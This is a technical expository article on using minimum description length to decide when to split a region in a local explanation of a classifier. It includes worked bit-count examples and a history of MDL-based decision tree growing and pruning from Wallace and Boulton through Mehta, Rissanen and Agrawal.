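# Minimum description length as a test for splitting a region in a local explanation of a classifier

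## Regions, local explanations and the length of a description

The minimum description length (MDL) principle, introduced by Jorma Rissanen in 1978, is a rule for choosing between models of the same data. Under this rule, the best model is the one that minimizes the total number of bits needed to write down the model and then the data with the model's help. Statisticians and computer scientists have used it to choose, for example, the degree of a polynomial or the size of a decision tree.

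The rule also applies to explanations of classifiers. A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a few classes, such as spam or not spam for an email. Many classifiers are too complicated to state in full, so people describe them in parts, with a simple rule for each part, and have to decide how many parts to use. A single rule for a wide range of inputs is short but has many exceptions. Two rules, one for each half of the range, may leave fewer exceptions but take longer to state. MDL measures both rules and exceptions in bits and selects the description with the smaller total.

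### One piece or several

A region is a part of the input space, such as all loan applicants aged 25 to 40 who earn between 30,000 and 50,000 a year. The word also refers to the data points in that part. A local explanation is a simple description of what the classifier does inside one region. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, write it as a pair (R, g), where R is a region around the input of interest and g is a simple classifier that approximates the complicated classifier f throughout R. They measure the error of g by the local loss, which is the probability that g and f give different answers on an input that falls in R. The fidelity of the explanation is one minus the local loss, or the share of inputs in R on which g and f agree.

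Several popular methods explain a prediction with a region and a local rule. Anchors (2018) returns a box in the input space and one constant answer for the whole box. Gradient-based methods in effect return a small ball around the input and a linear rule inside it. Shapley values, which divide the credit for a prediction among the features, come with no definite region or local rule, so the problem of when to split a region does not arise for them.

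A surrogate is a simple model fitted to a complicated classifier's outputs to explain the classifier. In *Explaining Neural Networks in Preference Learning*, Fossemò, Mignosi and colleagues (2026) built surrogates for neural networks that predict which of two recipes a person will prefer. They trained a learner of logical rules on the networks' predictions instead of on people's stated preferences. Such a surrogate makes an error when it disagrees with the network, whether or not the network is right about the person. It can therefore have high fidelity even when the network predicts badly.

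If a region R contains only a single input, a constant rule has perfect fidelity but explains nothing beyond that one output. If R is the whole input space, g has to replace f everywhere, and if it could do that well, nobody would need f. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg leave the ideal size open and treat size as a property of an explanation instead of a score. They do prove that small regions make explanations harder to check, so every split adds to the difficulty. An outsider who sees only a sample of inputs, with the classifier's answers and the explanations, can check an explanation only if several sampled points land in its region, and in high dimensions that may take an impractically large number of points.

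Fossemò and colleagues define an explanation on a region by two thresholds. The model's error must be within a tolerance ε of the smallest error that any model of its class achieves there, and its complexity (the number of rules, say) must not exceed a limit κ. The user sets both thresholds. Suppose one rule disagrees with the classifier on 10% of a region and a pair of rules disagrees on 4%. If the thresholds are loose enough, both descriptions qualify, and the definition gives no reason to prefer either. Choosing between them requires a way to weigh additional rules against errors, which code length provides.

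### Probabilities as code lengths

A sender can use zeros and ones to tell a receiver which of several outcomes occurred if the two agree beforehand on a codeword for each outcome. If the sender transmits many outcomes in a row, the receiver must be able to tell where each codeword ends. A prefix code guarantees this because no codeword is the beginning of another. Grünwald, in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, gives the example of outcomes a, b and c with the codewords 0, 10 and 11. If the codeword for c were 01 instead, this would no longer be a prefix code, and the message 010 could mean either "a, b" or "c, a".

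Short codewords are scarce. Of all endless strings of zeros and ones, half begin with 0 and a quarter begin with 10. In general a codeword of length L uses up a share 2^(−L) of them. No two codewords of a prefix code can use up the same string, so the shares cannot add up to more than one:

Σ 2^(−L(x)) ≤ 1

This is the Kraft inequality. Conversely, for any set of lengths that satisfies the inequality, a prefix code with those lengths exists. If each outcome of known probability p is given the length −log₂ p, the shares are the probabilities themselves. These add up to one, so a prefix code with these lengths exists. An outcome of probability 1/2 takes 1 bit, and one of probability 1/8 takes 3. Naming one of n equally likely possibilities takes log₂ n bits. If the outcomes actually occur with these probabilities, no other prefix code has a shorter average length.

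Suppose a classifier approves 90% of the applicants in some region. Encoding an approval then takes 0.15 bits and a refusal 3.32, an average of 0.47 bits per applicant, compared with 1 bit for someone who knows nothing about the region. These lengths can be fractions of a bit because the sender can encode a long message as a single unit, so that rounding adds less than one bit to the whole. MDL uses only the lengths and doesn't require building the codes.

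The scarcity of short codewords also makes compression count as evidence. By the Kraft inequality, a code can shorten at most a fraction 2^(−k) of all n-bit strings by k bits or more. Grünwald points out that the chance of saving 20 bits on the tosses of a fair coin is less than one in a million, whatever the code. This holds only if people choose the code before they look at the data, because afterwards anyone can assign the codeword 1 to the sequence that turned up.

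### Model first, then data

Rissanen's 1978 version of MDL uses a two-part code. The sender first describes a hypothesis H, then describes the data D with the help of H, and chooses the H for which the sum

L(H) + L(D given H)

is smallest. The first term is the model cost. For a description made of regions it covers the structure, the places where the regions divide and any fitted numbers. The second term is the data cost, which covers what the model leaves open, such as the exceptions to a rule.

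There is little dispute about the code length for the data. If a hypothesis H assigns the data probability P(D given H), the natural length is −log₂ of that probability. Grünwald shows that with any other choice, even when one of only two hypotheses generated the data, the method can keep choosing the wrong one however much data arrives. The code length for the model is harder to settle, since a given tree or rule may be short in one language and long in another, and Grünwald calls the approach "crude" for this reason. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) offers a partial remedy. It proves that "universal" two-part codes exist for sending labels given inputs, and that their best total length never exceeds that of any other two-part code by more than a constant, which does not depend on the data. This guarantee is reassuring for a million points, but for a region with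 a few dozen, the constant can be larger than everything else in the sum.

The length of a model's description can also be read as a prior probability. Code lengths correspond to probabilities, so a sender who uses 10 bits to state a hypothesis has, in effect, given it a prior probability of 2^(−10). The hypothesis with the shortest two-part message is then the one with the highest posterior probability. Quinlan and Rivest (1989), in *Inferring Decision Trees Using the Minimum Description Length Principle*, explain this equivalence but still recommend thinking in terms of codes, because they say people find it easier to think about how to encode a tree than about how probable it is.

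### What a fitted number costs

Most models contain numbers fitted to the data, such as the share of positives in a region. A real number can have infinitely many digits, but the sender can transmit only a finite number of them.

Suppose the region holds n = 1,024 points. The observed share of positives is a whole number of 1,024ths, so the sender could state it exactly in about log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits. But the data don't justify that much precision, because chance alone moves an observed share by roughly 1/√n, here 1/32. If the sender rounds to the nearest 32nd, stating the share takes only 5 bits. The rounded value is off by at most 1/64, so near a share of one half, rounding saves 5 bits on the share and adds at most about 0.7 bits to the description of the 1,024 labels.

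The argument works for any n. A grid with steps of about 1/√n has about √n values, and naming one of them costs log₂ √n, which is half of log₂ n. With k fitted numbers the total comes to

−log₂ P(D given the best fit) + (k/2) log₂ n + a constant.

*Minimum Description Length Revisited* (Grünwald and Roos, 2019) calls this the MDL or BIC expansion. BIC is the Bayesian information criterion, which Gideon Schwarz published in 1978, the same year as Rissanen's paper. It ranks models by k ln n − 2 ln P(D given the best fit). Half of this is the code length above without its constant, measured in nats (the unit for natural logarithms, about 1.443 bits). Comparing regressions by BIC is therefore a rough form of MDL.

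The formula requires a well-behaved family of models and data whose best-fitting value stays away from the edge of its range. A good split produces regions where the share of positives is 0 or 1, which violates the second condition. Grünwald adds that, in general, the approximation is valid only when k is much smaller than n. This is no longer true when a description keeps splitting until each region holds a handful of points.

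### Thirty-two inputs

In this example, a region contains 32 inputs, and a classifier labels 16 positive and 16 negative. Each input has 4 features. The 32 values of each feature all differ, so there are 31 places to cut per feature. The sender and receiver both have the inputs, but only the sender has the labels.

To describe the region as one piece, the sender can use a code that Quinlan and Rivest proposed: state the number of positives, then state which of the strings with that many positives it is. The number lies between 0 and 32, so there are 33 possibilities, and 601,080,390 strings of 32 labels contain exactly 16 positives. The cost is

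log₂ 33 + log₂ C(32,16) = 5.04 + 29.16 = 34.2 bits.

One more bit, meaning "leaf", tells the receiver that no split follows. The total is 35.2 bits.

That is more than the 32 bits needed to send the 32 labels one by one. The code shortens lopsided strings but slightly lengthens balanced ones, so it can't compress a region that is half positive and half negative when the region is treated as one piece. Excluding the leaf bit, the excess is 2.2 bits, which is the overhead of encoding a fitted number. It equals half of log₂ 32, or 2.5, plus a constant that is about −0.3 in this case. Stating the count takes 5 bits, but the rest of the message is then shorter by most of that amount, because the receiver can rule out every string with a different count.

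The same length has a second derivation, which Quinlan and Rivest credit to Rissanen. A sender transmits the labels one at a time and, after t labels of which s are positive, assigns probability (s + 1)/(t + 2) to the next label being positive. For n labels, k of them positive, the product of the probabilities assigned to the labels sent is 1 / ((n + 1) · C(n,k)), whatever their order. The code length for this probability is exactly that of the count followed by the string. A region therefore has a short code when the labels already sent predict the next one well.

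Now suppose that one feature separates the classes perfectly at its middle cut, with all 16 negatives on one side and all 16 positives on the other. The sender uses 3 bits for the structure (one for the split and one for each leaf), 2 bits to identify one of the 4 features and log₂ 31 = 4.95 bits to identify the cut. Sending the number of positives in each half takes another log₂ 17 = 4.09 bits per half. These counts determine the labels, because only one string of 16 labels has no positives and only one has 16. The total is 18.1 bits, about half the length for the single piece, so MDL splits the region. Quinlan and Rivest's code for trees also includes a default class at each leaf, which this simpler version omits.

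In the pure halves, which are at the edge of the range, each count takes 4.09 bits to encode, compared with about 2 under the half-log rule. Normalized maximum likelihood, a one-part code, removes this unevenness by adding the same excess length for every string.

If the halves hold 6 and 10 positives instead, each needs another log₂ 8,008 = 12.97 bits to identify its string. The split then costs 44.1 bits, and the region stays whole. Other divisions fall in between:

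| Positives in the two halves | Inputs that a majority rule in each half gets right | Cost with the split (bits) | Cheaper than 35.2? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 16 | 32 of 32 | 18.1 | yes |
| 1 and 15 | 30 of 32 | 26.1 | yes |
| 2 and 14 | 28 of 32 | 31.9 | yes |
| 3 and 13 | 26 of 32 | 36.4 | no |
| 6 and 10 | 20 of 32 | 44.1 | no |
| 8 and 8 | 16 of 32 | 45.4 | no |

A description that splits a region must also state the split. In the last row, the split achieves nothing, and the description is 10.2 bits longer than if the region were left alone. About 9 of those bits state the extra structure, the feature and the cut, and the other 1.3 come from stating two proportions instead of one. A split shortens the description only if it saves more than this on the labels.

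In the row with 3 and 13 positives, the split would raise the share of inputs that a simple rule gets right from 50% to 81%, but it is rejected under MDL because it makes the description 1.2 bits longer. With ten times as many inputs in the same proportions (30 and 130 positives in halves of 160, and 319 places to cut), the single piece takes 324.8 bits and the split takes 243.5, a saving of 81 bits. The bits saved on labels grow in proportion to the number of points, while the bits needed to state the split grow only with the logarithm, so the same pattern can justify a split at 320 points but not at 32.

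The description length also depends on how many splits the sender could have chosen from. If there were 4,096 features instead of 4, naming the feature would take 12 bits rather than 2. A clean split would still be worth making, with a total of 28.1 bits, but a split with 2 positives on one side and 14 on the other would now take 41.9 bits and fail the test. This stricter test is sensible because, among thousands of features, some split will separate 32 labels fairly well by chance.

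### Labels, outputs or inputs

The arithmetic is the same wherever the 32 labels come from. What the answer means is not.

Quinlan and Rivest aim to classify new objects well. In their setup, a sender and a receiver share a table of objects and features, and the sender transmits the true class of each object, which the receiver lacks. A split that shortens this message reflects a regularity in the world that the data are strong enough to support. To explain a black box, a classifier whose workings are hidden or too complicated to follow, the sender transmits the classifier's outputs instead, so a split that shortens the message reflects a regularity in the classifier.

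The classifier's outputs and the true labels can disagree about whether to split a region. Suppose a split puts 16 inputs on each side, the classifier calls everything on one side negative and everything on the other positive, and the true labels differ from its outputs on three inputs on each side. The outputs then divide into 0 and 16 positives, and describing them takes 18.1 bits with the split and 35.2 without it, so the test favors splitting. The true labels divide into 3 and 13 positives, and describing them takes 36.4 bits with the split and 35.2 without it, so the test favors keeping the region whole. Both results are correct, because the classifier does have a boundary there and 32 true labels are too few to justify drawing one.

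The source of n also differs. True labels are usually limited to what somebody has collected, whereas one can query a black box as often as one likes. Fossemò and colleagues treat the network as an oracle and query it on instances they sample themselves. As the ten-times-larger region showed, more points make it easier for a split to shorten the total description. With enough queries, almost any real difference in the classifier's behaviour, however slight, will justify a split, so a bit total for a black box means little unless one knows how many queries were used and which part of the input space they came from.

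One can also encode the inputs themselves. In both versions of the game so far, the receiver already has them, so they add nothing to the description length. In *Telling Cause from Effect using MDL-based Local and Global Regression*, Marx and Vreeken (2017) write L(X) for the description length of one variable's values and L(Y given X) for that of another's once the first is known. Computing L(Y given X) involves a similar choice between one piece and several. They fit one global curve, allow extra local curves at particular values of X, and keep the local curves only if they shorten the total.

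The description length of the inputs depends on where the points lie. Suppose the applicants in a region form two tight clumps, and the classifier approves everyone in both. Splitting the region in two shortens the description of the applicants' positions, but only adds length to the description of the outputs. If the applicants are instead spread evenly over the region and the classifier's boundary runs through the middle, a split shortens the description of the outputs but not that of the positions.

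Adding the description lengths of the positions and the labels does not give an adequate test for a split, because the positions take far more bits. Stating 4 features for each of 32 inputs, at 10 bits a feature, takes 1,280 bits, while the labels take about 35. A split that shortened the description of the positions by 3% would save more bits than all the labels take, so the region would be split there regardless of how the classifier behaved.

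## Decision trees: the first codes for deciding on a split (1968–1998)

### Recording a collection briefly

The oldest work of this kind encoded only positions, not labels. Wallace and Boulton (1968), in *An information measure for classification*, wanted to sort things into classes that nobody had defined in advance. They asked how briefly someone could record a table of measurements. Without classes, the record lists the values for each thing, while a record with classes contains the number of classes, a dictionary of class names, a description of each class (such as the average and spread of each measurement), the class of each thing, and how far each thing deviates from its class. If the things in a class lie close together, the deviations are small and take few bits, which can save more bits than the description of the class uses. Wallace and Boulton proposed that the best classification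 has the shortest record.

They also worked out how precisely to state each number. For the mean of n values with standard deviation σ, the best rounding step is σ√(12/n). If the lengths of 48 animals have a standard deviation of 2 cm, the record should give their mean to the nearest centimetre. The first results from their program, SNOB, agreed well with conventional taxonomy. When they classified six species of fur seals, they found that the spread of a measurement could differ between species, so they kept a separate spread for each class, although this took extra bits.

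Wallace and his colleagues developed this idea as minimum message length (MML). Rissanen published MDL ten years after the SNOB paper, and Li and Vitanyi (1997), in *Hypothesis Identification by Minimum Description Length*, credit both lines of work. The two schools differ mostly over prior probabilities. Writers on MML state their priors openly, whereas Rissanen looked for codes that depend on priors as little as possible. He also expected MDL to determine the proper size of a decision tree "without the usually needed fudge factors". Quinlan and Rivest quote this remark and set out to test it.

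### Fourteen Saturday mornings

A decision tree sorts an object by a series of questions about its features. Each path of answers ends at a leaf, which covers one region of the input space and gives one class. Quinlan and Rivest's example is a table of 14 Saturday mornings with four features: outlook (sunny, overcast or rain), temperature (hot, mild or cool), humidity (high or normal) and wind (yes or no). Nine mornings suit an unnamed activity and belong to class P, and the other five belong to class N. The receiver has the whole table except the class column.

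Sending that column letter by letter takes 14 bits. Sending the number of Ps and then identifying the column among the 2,002 with that many Ps takes slightly more, log₂ 15 + log₂ 2,002 = 14.874 bits. To use fewer than 14 bits, the sender has to exploit a connection between the class and the features.

In Quinlan and Rivest's code, the sender goes through the tree from the top, finishing each branch before starting the next. A 1 announces a question and a 0 announces a leaf. After each 1, the sender names the feature, which takes log₂ of the number of features not yet used on that path. After each 0 comes the leaf's default class, the more common class among its objects. The sender then lists the exceptions in each leaf, meaning the objects that do not belong to the default class. In a leaf with n objects there can be at most b exceptions, where b is n/2 rounded down, so stating that there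 are k of them and where they are takes

L(n, k, b) = log₂(b + 1) + log₂ C(n, k) bits.

With two classes, naming the default class makes little difference to the length, because it takes one bit and saves about one bit on the count.

One tree classifies all 14 mornings correctly. It asks about the outlook first, then about humidity if the morning is sunny and about wind if it is rainy, and it answers P for every overcast morning. The tree has three questions and five leaves, so its structure takes 8 bits, its default classes 5 and its feature names 2 + 2 log₂ 3 = 5.17. That makes 18.17 bits. There are no exceptions, but the sender still has to state this for each leaf, at a cost of 5.59 bits. The same formulas give the lengths for smaller trees:

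| Tree | Tree (bits) | Exceptions (bits) | Total (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One leaf, always P | 2.00 | 13.97 | 15.97 |
| One question, about humidity | 7.00 | 11.94 | 18.94 |
| One question, about outlook | 9.00 | 11.40 | 20.40 |
| Three questions, five leaves | 18.17 | 5.59 | 23.75 |

The tree that makes no mistakes has the longest description, and the tree without any questions has the shortest. Quinlan and Rivest accept this result and conclude that 14 rows justify only guessing P every time. Even this description is 2 bits longer than the bare column, so the code reveals no regularity.

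The humidity question beats the outlook question even though outlook leaves shorter exceptions, because outlook has three answers and the third branch needs a leaf of its own. An earlier method of Quinlan's measured only how well a question separates the classes, and it put outlook at the top of the tree. Such a measure unfairly favors questions with many possible answers. In the extreme case, asking for the row number separates the 14 mornings perfectly but doesn't help predict a fifteenth. Under the MDL code, the row-number tree needs 14 leaves, and describing them takes 28 bits, twice the length of the column itself.

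An inefficient code for trees makes the chosen trees too small, while an inefficient code for exceptions makes them too large. Quinlan and Rivest found an inefficiency in their own code for trees, which marked each question with a 1 and each leaf with a 0. Using one bit for each works well when every question has two answers, because the tree then has almost as many questions as leaves. When questions have more answers, leaves are much more common and should have a shorter codeword. Quinlan and Rivest fixed this by encoding the string of 1s and 0s like a list of exceptions, which is shorter when there are few 1s.

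### Weighing the tree against its exceptions

The link between code lengths and prior probabilities gives the user a way to adjust the test. Quinlan and Rivest assign a string of t bits the probability

(1 − 1/r) · (1/(2r))^t,

where r is a number greater than 1. The first factor makes the probabilities of all strings add up to one, and a larger r makes long strings less probable. They allow one value, r_T, for the string that describes the tree and another, r_D, for the string that describes the exceptions. If these strings have t and d bits, Bayes's rule gives

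−log₂ P(tree given data) = c_T · t + c_D · d + a constant,

with c_T = log₂(2r_T) and c_D = log₂(2r_D). When the two weights are equal, the most probable tree is the one with the smallest t + d, as in ordinary MDL. Raising r_T penalizes large trees, and in the limit leaves only a single leaf. Raising r_D penalizes exceptions until the best tree is one without any, if such a tree exists.

Only the ratio of the weights matters, so the user can minimize t + c·d, where c = c_D/c_T. This has roughly the same effect as copying every row of the table c times. With c = 2, the total for the Saturday mornings is 29.9 for the single leaf, 30.9 for the humidity question, 31.8 for the outlook question and 29.3 for the tree with five leaves. Doubling the weight on exceptions therefore changes the best tree from one with no questions to one with three. The total is then roughly the length of a message about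 28 mornings, 14 of them copies, rather than a message about the actual table.

Quinlan and Rivest tested the method on six datasets, using two thirds of each to build a tree and the rest to measure its error rate. They compared it with C4, a program of Quinlan's that prunes branches according to a pessimistic estimate of their errors. C4 gives varying results on the same data, so its tree sizes are averages:

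| Dataset | Leaves, MDL | Leaves, C4 | Error, MDL | Error, C4 | Error, MDL with c = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypo | 11 | 11.0 | 0.6% | 0.55% | 0.6% |
| Discordant | 15 | 13.6 | 1.9% | 1.25% | 1.8% |
| LED | 83 | 56.0 | 26.9% | 28.1% | 27.0% |
| Credit | 14 | 32.5 | 17.4% | 16.1% | 13.5% |
| Endgame | 15 | 62.6 | 17.9% | 13.6% | 11.5% |
| Prob-Disj | 17 | 42.6 | 20.5% | 14.9% | 13.5% |

Quinlan and Rivest judged that the MDL trees "compare favorably" with C4's. That seems generous for the unweighted version, which had a lower error rate than C4 only on LED. On Credit, Endgame and Prob-Disj, its trees were less than half the size of C4's but made more errors. Quinlan and Rivest conceded that the Endgame and Prob-Disj trees were probably too small, and suspected that their codes still had some inefficiencies.

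Setting c to 2 reduced the error rate on those three datasets to below C4's. The Endgame tree grew from 15 leaves to 35 and the Prob-Disj tree from 17 to 45. A weight of 8 was too high for Credit, where the tree reached 76 leaves and the error rate rose back to 17.0%. Quinlan and Rivest had little theory to justify any value except 1, and they left the question open. So the first full trial of MDL on decision trees ended with an arbitrary weight, which Rissanen had hoped to avoid. Gatterbauer (2025), in *Foundations and Applications of Information Theory*, still teaches the cost of a decision tree as α times the length of the tree plus the length of its exceptions, where the user sets α.

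Buntine (1991), in *Learning Classification Trees*, argued that no single code suits all problems. In medical data many features may be irrelevant, so a strong preference for small trees is reasonable. In the LED problem, where a program must recognize digits on a faulty display, every light carries some information about the digit, so a larger tree is more plausible. Buntine grew full trees and, for each of a range of priors, kept the most probable pruned version. With a carefully chosen prior, this method usually beat C4 and CART, a widely used program by Leo Breiman and colleagues, but the results were "unduly sensitive" to the choice of prior.

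Buntine's explanation is that trees, unlike polynomials, do not form a single sequence of increasing complexity. The few polynomials that fit well are usually similar, such as those of degree three and four, but with a small dataset, many quite different trees can be almost equally probable. Buntine therefore averaged the predictions of many trees, weighting each by its probability, and found this consistently at least as accurate as the other methods, though slower. Averaging does not help someone who wants an explanation, because a weighted mixture of trees has no single set of regions to read. The near-ties remain a problem even if one tree has the shortest code, since a tree only one or two bits longer might divide the space along entirely different features.

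### An error that cancels out

In 1993 Wallace and Jon Patrick reported an error in how Quinlan and Rivest's derivation of message lengths converts strings into probabilities, and showed that the error did not affect the trees. The formula with r spreads probability over all strings of zeros and ones, as though any of them might be a message. But the code for trees is a prefix code, so a tree of t bits already has probability 2^(−t), without any further factor for its length.

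With r = 2, the formula gives ½ · 4^(−t) instead, which in effect counts every bit twice. The humidity tree, at 7 bits, should have a prior probability of 1/128, but the formula gives 1/32,768. The bits for the exceptions are also doubled, and minimizing 2t + 2d selects the same tree as minimizing t + d. The error therefore affects only the estimate of how much more probable one tree is than another. For the Saturday mornings, the single leaf is 7.8 bits shorter than the tree with five leaves, which corresponds to odds of about 220 to 1, but the doubled lengths would give odds of about 49,000 to 1.

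Wallace and Patrick also improved the code for trees whose questions have several answers, using the number of branches at a node's parent to predict whether the node is a leaf. *Decision Trees / Classification Trees*, an online tutorial on MML, gives the lengths for a tree in which every question has m answers. In such a tree, about one node in m is a question, so a question should take log₂ m bits and a leaf log₂(m/(m − 1)). With three answers, that is 1.58 bits for a question and 0.58 for a leaf.

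Their other change concerns the labels inside a leaf. Quinlan and Rivest's code treats every possible number of exceptions as equally likely. In a useful tree, though, most leaves are nearly pure, since the purpose of the questions is to separate the classes. A more flexible code starts from Rissanen's label-by-label version and, after t labels of which s are positive, gives the next one the probability

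(s + α)/(t + 2α)

of being positive. Setting α to 1 gives back the original code. A smaller α shortens the code for pure leaves and lengthens it for mixed ones:

| α | 16 labels, all alike (bits) | 16 labels, 8 of each class (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.09 | 17.7 |
| 0.5 | 2.84 | 18.3 |
| 0.1 | 1.45 | 20.2 |

Wallace suggested fitting α to the data instead of fixing it in advance. Buntine describes another of Wallace's proposals, to make α smaller at deeper leaves, but sees no inherent reason why the leaves of a larger tree should be purer. In the clean split of the 32 inputs, an α of 0.1 shortens the code for the two leaves from 8.2 bits to 2.9. A code with a small α suits a deterministic black-box classifier, because its outputs contain no random noise and small regions are often pure.

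### A threshold for a single cut

A numerical feature such as age has no fixed list of values, so the tree splits it by whether the value lies above or below a cut. Quinlan and Rivest encode the cut as one of the values in the data. Some cuts can also be given shorter codes than others. In *Decision Trees / Classification Trees*, the median takes 1 bit, each quartile 3 bits and each of the next four values 5 bits, so an off-centre cut has to separate the classes better to justify its longer code. Quinlan and Rivest tried several codes for cuts and had difficulty telling which performed better.

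Fayyad and Irani (1993) turned the MDL comparison into a threshold test for each proposed cut. For a set S of N inputs sorted by one feature and containing k classes, Ent(S) is the entropy of the labels, the average number of bits per label under a code fitted to the class proportions. Without a cut, the sender needs N · Ent(S) bits for the labels and about k · Ent(S) bits to describe the code.

To describe a cut into S₁ and S₂, the sender first needs log₂(N − 1) bits to state which gap between neighbouring inputs contains the cut. The sender also has to state which classes occur on each side. Each of the k classes can occur on the left, on the right or on both sides, which gives 3^k combinations. Two of these are impossible because they leave one side empty, so stating the combination takes log₂(3^k − 2) bits. The sender then encodes the labels on each side with a code fitted to that side.

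The gain of a cut is the number of bits it saves per label:

Gain = Ent(S) − (N₁/N) · Ent(S₁) − (N₂/N) · Ent(S₂),

where N₁ and N₂ are the numbers of inputs on the two sides. The description with the cut is shorter exactly when

Gain > log₂(N − 1)/N + Δ/N,

Δ = log₂(3^k − 2) − [k · Ent(S) − k₁ · Ent(S₁) − k₂ · Ent(S₂)],

and k₁ and k₂ are the numbers of classes on each side.

For the 32 inputs, a cut that separates the classes perfectly has a gain of 1 against a threshold of 0.18, so the program accepts it. A cut that leaves 6 positives on one side and 10 on the other has a gain of 0.046 against a threshold of 0.30, so the program rejects it. The full tree code led to the same decision in both cases.

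The two criteria disagree about the cut with 3 positives on one side and 13 on the other. Its gain is 0.304 and the threshold is 0.267, so the program accepts it with 1.2 bits to spare, whereas the tree code rejects it by 1.2 bits. Most of the discrepancy arises because Fayyad and Irani's formula compares cuts along one feature, so it leaves out the 2 bits that identify the feature and the 2 extra bits that encode a question and a second leaf. The tree code becomes stricter as the number of features grows, but the threshold stays at 0.267, so a program that searches thousands of features for the best cut will accept more cuts that work only by chance.

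After accepting a cut, the program applies the same test to each side and stops when no cut passes, so it can divide one feature into several intervals. Fayyad and Irani report that this method produced better decision trees on several real-world datasets.

### When no single cut pays

If a procedure stops as soon as a split fails to shorten the description, it can miss a better description. The standard example is exclusive-or, where an input is positive if exactly one of two features is high. The two features together determine the class, although either one alone gives no information about it.

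Suppose a region contains 64 inputs with 4 features, and two of the features follow this pattern, with 16 inputs in each of the four combinations of high and low. Under the code used for the 32 inputs, describing the region as one piece takes 67.7 bits. Cutting the first feature in the middle leaves 32 inputs on each side, half of them positive, and raises the total to 79.4 bits. A program that tests one split at a time would reject this cut and stop. But each side is a copy of the original 32-input region, and cutting it on the second feature reduces its description from 35.2 bits to 18.1. Making that second cut on both sides brings the total to 45.2 bits, a third less than for the single piece.

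The Saturday mornings data show a milder form of the same effect. With c = 2, every tree with one question has a longer description length than the single leaf, but the tree with three questions has a shorter one.

One remedy is to look ahead by working out the best subtree of depth two or three below each question before choosing one. This would find the exclusive-or pattern, but *Decision Trees / Classification Trees* notes that the running time increases rapidly with the number of levels. For numerical features, Pfahringer's *Compression-Based Discretization of Continuous Attributes* instead applies MDL to a whole set of cuts at once, which solves some of the problems of measures that judge each cut separately.

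Quinlan and Rivest grow the tree first and evaluate it afterwards. Their program keeps adding the question that gives the shortest total description, even when that description is longer than before, until the tree makes no mistakes or cannot grow further. It then removes questions as long as this shortens the description. In the example with 64 inputs, the two lower cuts each save 17 bits, so the program would keep both of them and the upper cut.

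However, pruning can keep only the splits found while growing the tree. In the same example, a cut that separates a single input from the other 63 gives a description of 77.6 bits, shorter than the 79.4 bits for the middle cut. A program that always chooses the cut with the shortest description would begin with this useless one and might never reach the tree with four clean regions. Quinlan and Rivest mention looking ahead as a more elaborate way to search.

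### Pruning from the bottom up

Mehta, Rissanen and Agrawal (1995), in *MDL-based Decision Tree Pruning*, leave the growing to an existing program and use MDL only for pruning. Their algorithm starts at the leaves and works upward. At each question it compares two costs:

- as a leaf: the cost of announcing a leaf, plus the cost of its labels
- as a question: the cost of announcing a question, plus the cost of its cut, plus the lowest costs already found for its branches

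If coding a node as a leaf takes no more bits than coding its subtree, the algorithm deletes everything below the node. The total code length is a sum over the nodes, so the best way to prune one branch doesn't depend on how the others are pruned. A single pass therefore finds the tree with the shortest code among all those that pruning could produce.

Quinlan and Rivest's pruning does not guarantee this, because it tests a question for removal only when all its branches end in leaves. Suppose an upper question adds 10 bits and a question below it saves 4. Their pruning keeps the lower question because it saves bits, and so never tests the upper one. The bottom-up comparison removes the whole branch because it takes 6 bits more than a leaf.

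Mehta and colleagues also changed how the labels in a leaf add to the description length. They predict each label to be the most common class among the labels before it in the leaf. Each mistake adds one nat, although the user can make some kinds of mistakes add more. They count mistakes because the tree's purpose is to avoid misclassification, and they use the ordinary code length only to break ties.

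This choice can change which regions the description contains. Suppose a classifier approves 150 of the 200 applicants in a region, and a cut divides them into one half with 90 approvals out of 100 and another with 60 out of 100. The best single answer is "approve" in both halves, so the description is wrong about 50 applicants with or without the cut. A criterion that counts mistakes therefore favors a single region. The code from the 32-input example favors the cut, which shortens the total by about 3.5 bits because it separates applicants with a 90% approval rate from those with a 60% rate. The cut is useful if the explanation gives an approval rate as well as an answer, but if it gives only an answer, the cut adds a rule without improving fidelity.

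This scheme needs few bits to describe a tree's structure. The sender doesn't have to name the feature that each question uses, on the assumption that the receiver already knows this for the fully grown tree. Each numerical cut takes a fixed q nats, where q stands for the precision of the cut. Mehta and colleagues tried values of 1, 2, 4 and 6 on seven datasets and settled on 1, which is about 1.44 bits, compared with 4.95 bits for one of 31 cuts in the 32-input example. They then compared the error rates with those of cost-complexity pruning, pessimistic pruning and the version in C4.5, the successor to C4. Cost-complexity pruning repeats the whole procedure on different parts of the data to find the right size of tree, while the other two adjust the error rates on the training data.

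| Dataset | Cost-complexity | C4.5 | Pessimistic | MDL, q = 1 | MDL, q = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australian | 14.9% | 15.5% | 15.8% | 15.3% | 15.8% |
| Diabetes | 25.4% | 24.7% | 27.0% | 24.1% | 24.1% |
| DNA | 8.6% | 8.5% | 9.1% | 8.1% | 8.1% |
| Letter | 15.7% | 15.7% | 15.1% | 15.8% | 22.3% |
| Satimage | 15.3% | 14.8% | 15.1% | 14.6% | 16.0% |
| Segment | 5.2% | 5.3% | 5.2% | 5.5% | 7.0% |
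| Vehicle | 30.3% | 29.2% | 29.1% | 29.3% | 33.7% |

With q = 1, MDL had the lowest error rate on three datasets and came within one percentage point of the best method on the others. Its trees were significantly smaller than those of C4.5 and pessimistic pruning, though cost-complexity pruning produced the smallest. MDL and the two faster methods took about a tenth as long as cost-complexity pruning because they grow only one tree.

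These results are better than those of Quinlan and Rivest, but the last column shows how much they depend on q. On the Letter data, raising q from 1 to 6 increased the error rate from 15.8% to 22.3%, because the algorithm removed too many useful questions. The precision of a cut controls the balance between tree and exceptions much as c does. Mehta and colleagues chose q by looking at error rates, including those on the seven datasets in the comparison, which gives MDL a slight advantage over the other methods.

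A 1998 version of bottom-up pruning has no such parameter. It removes a branch if encoding the labels in its separate regions, and the paths to those regions, takes more bits than encoding the same labels as one group. On 18 datasets, its accuracy was comparable to other methods', and its trees were close to optimally pruned.

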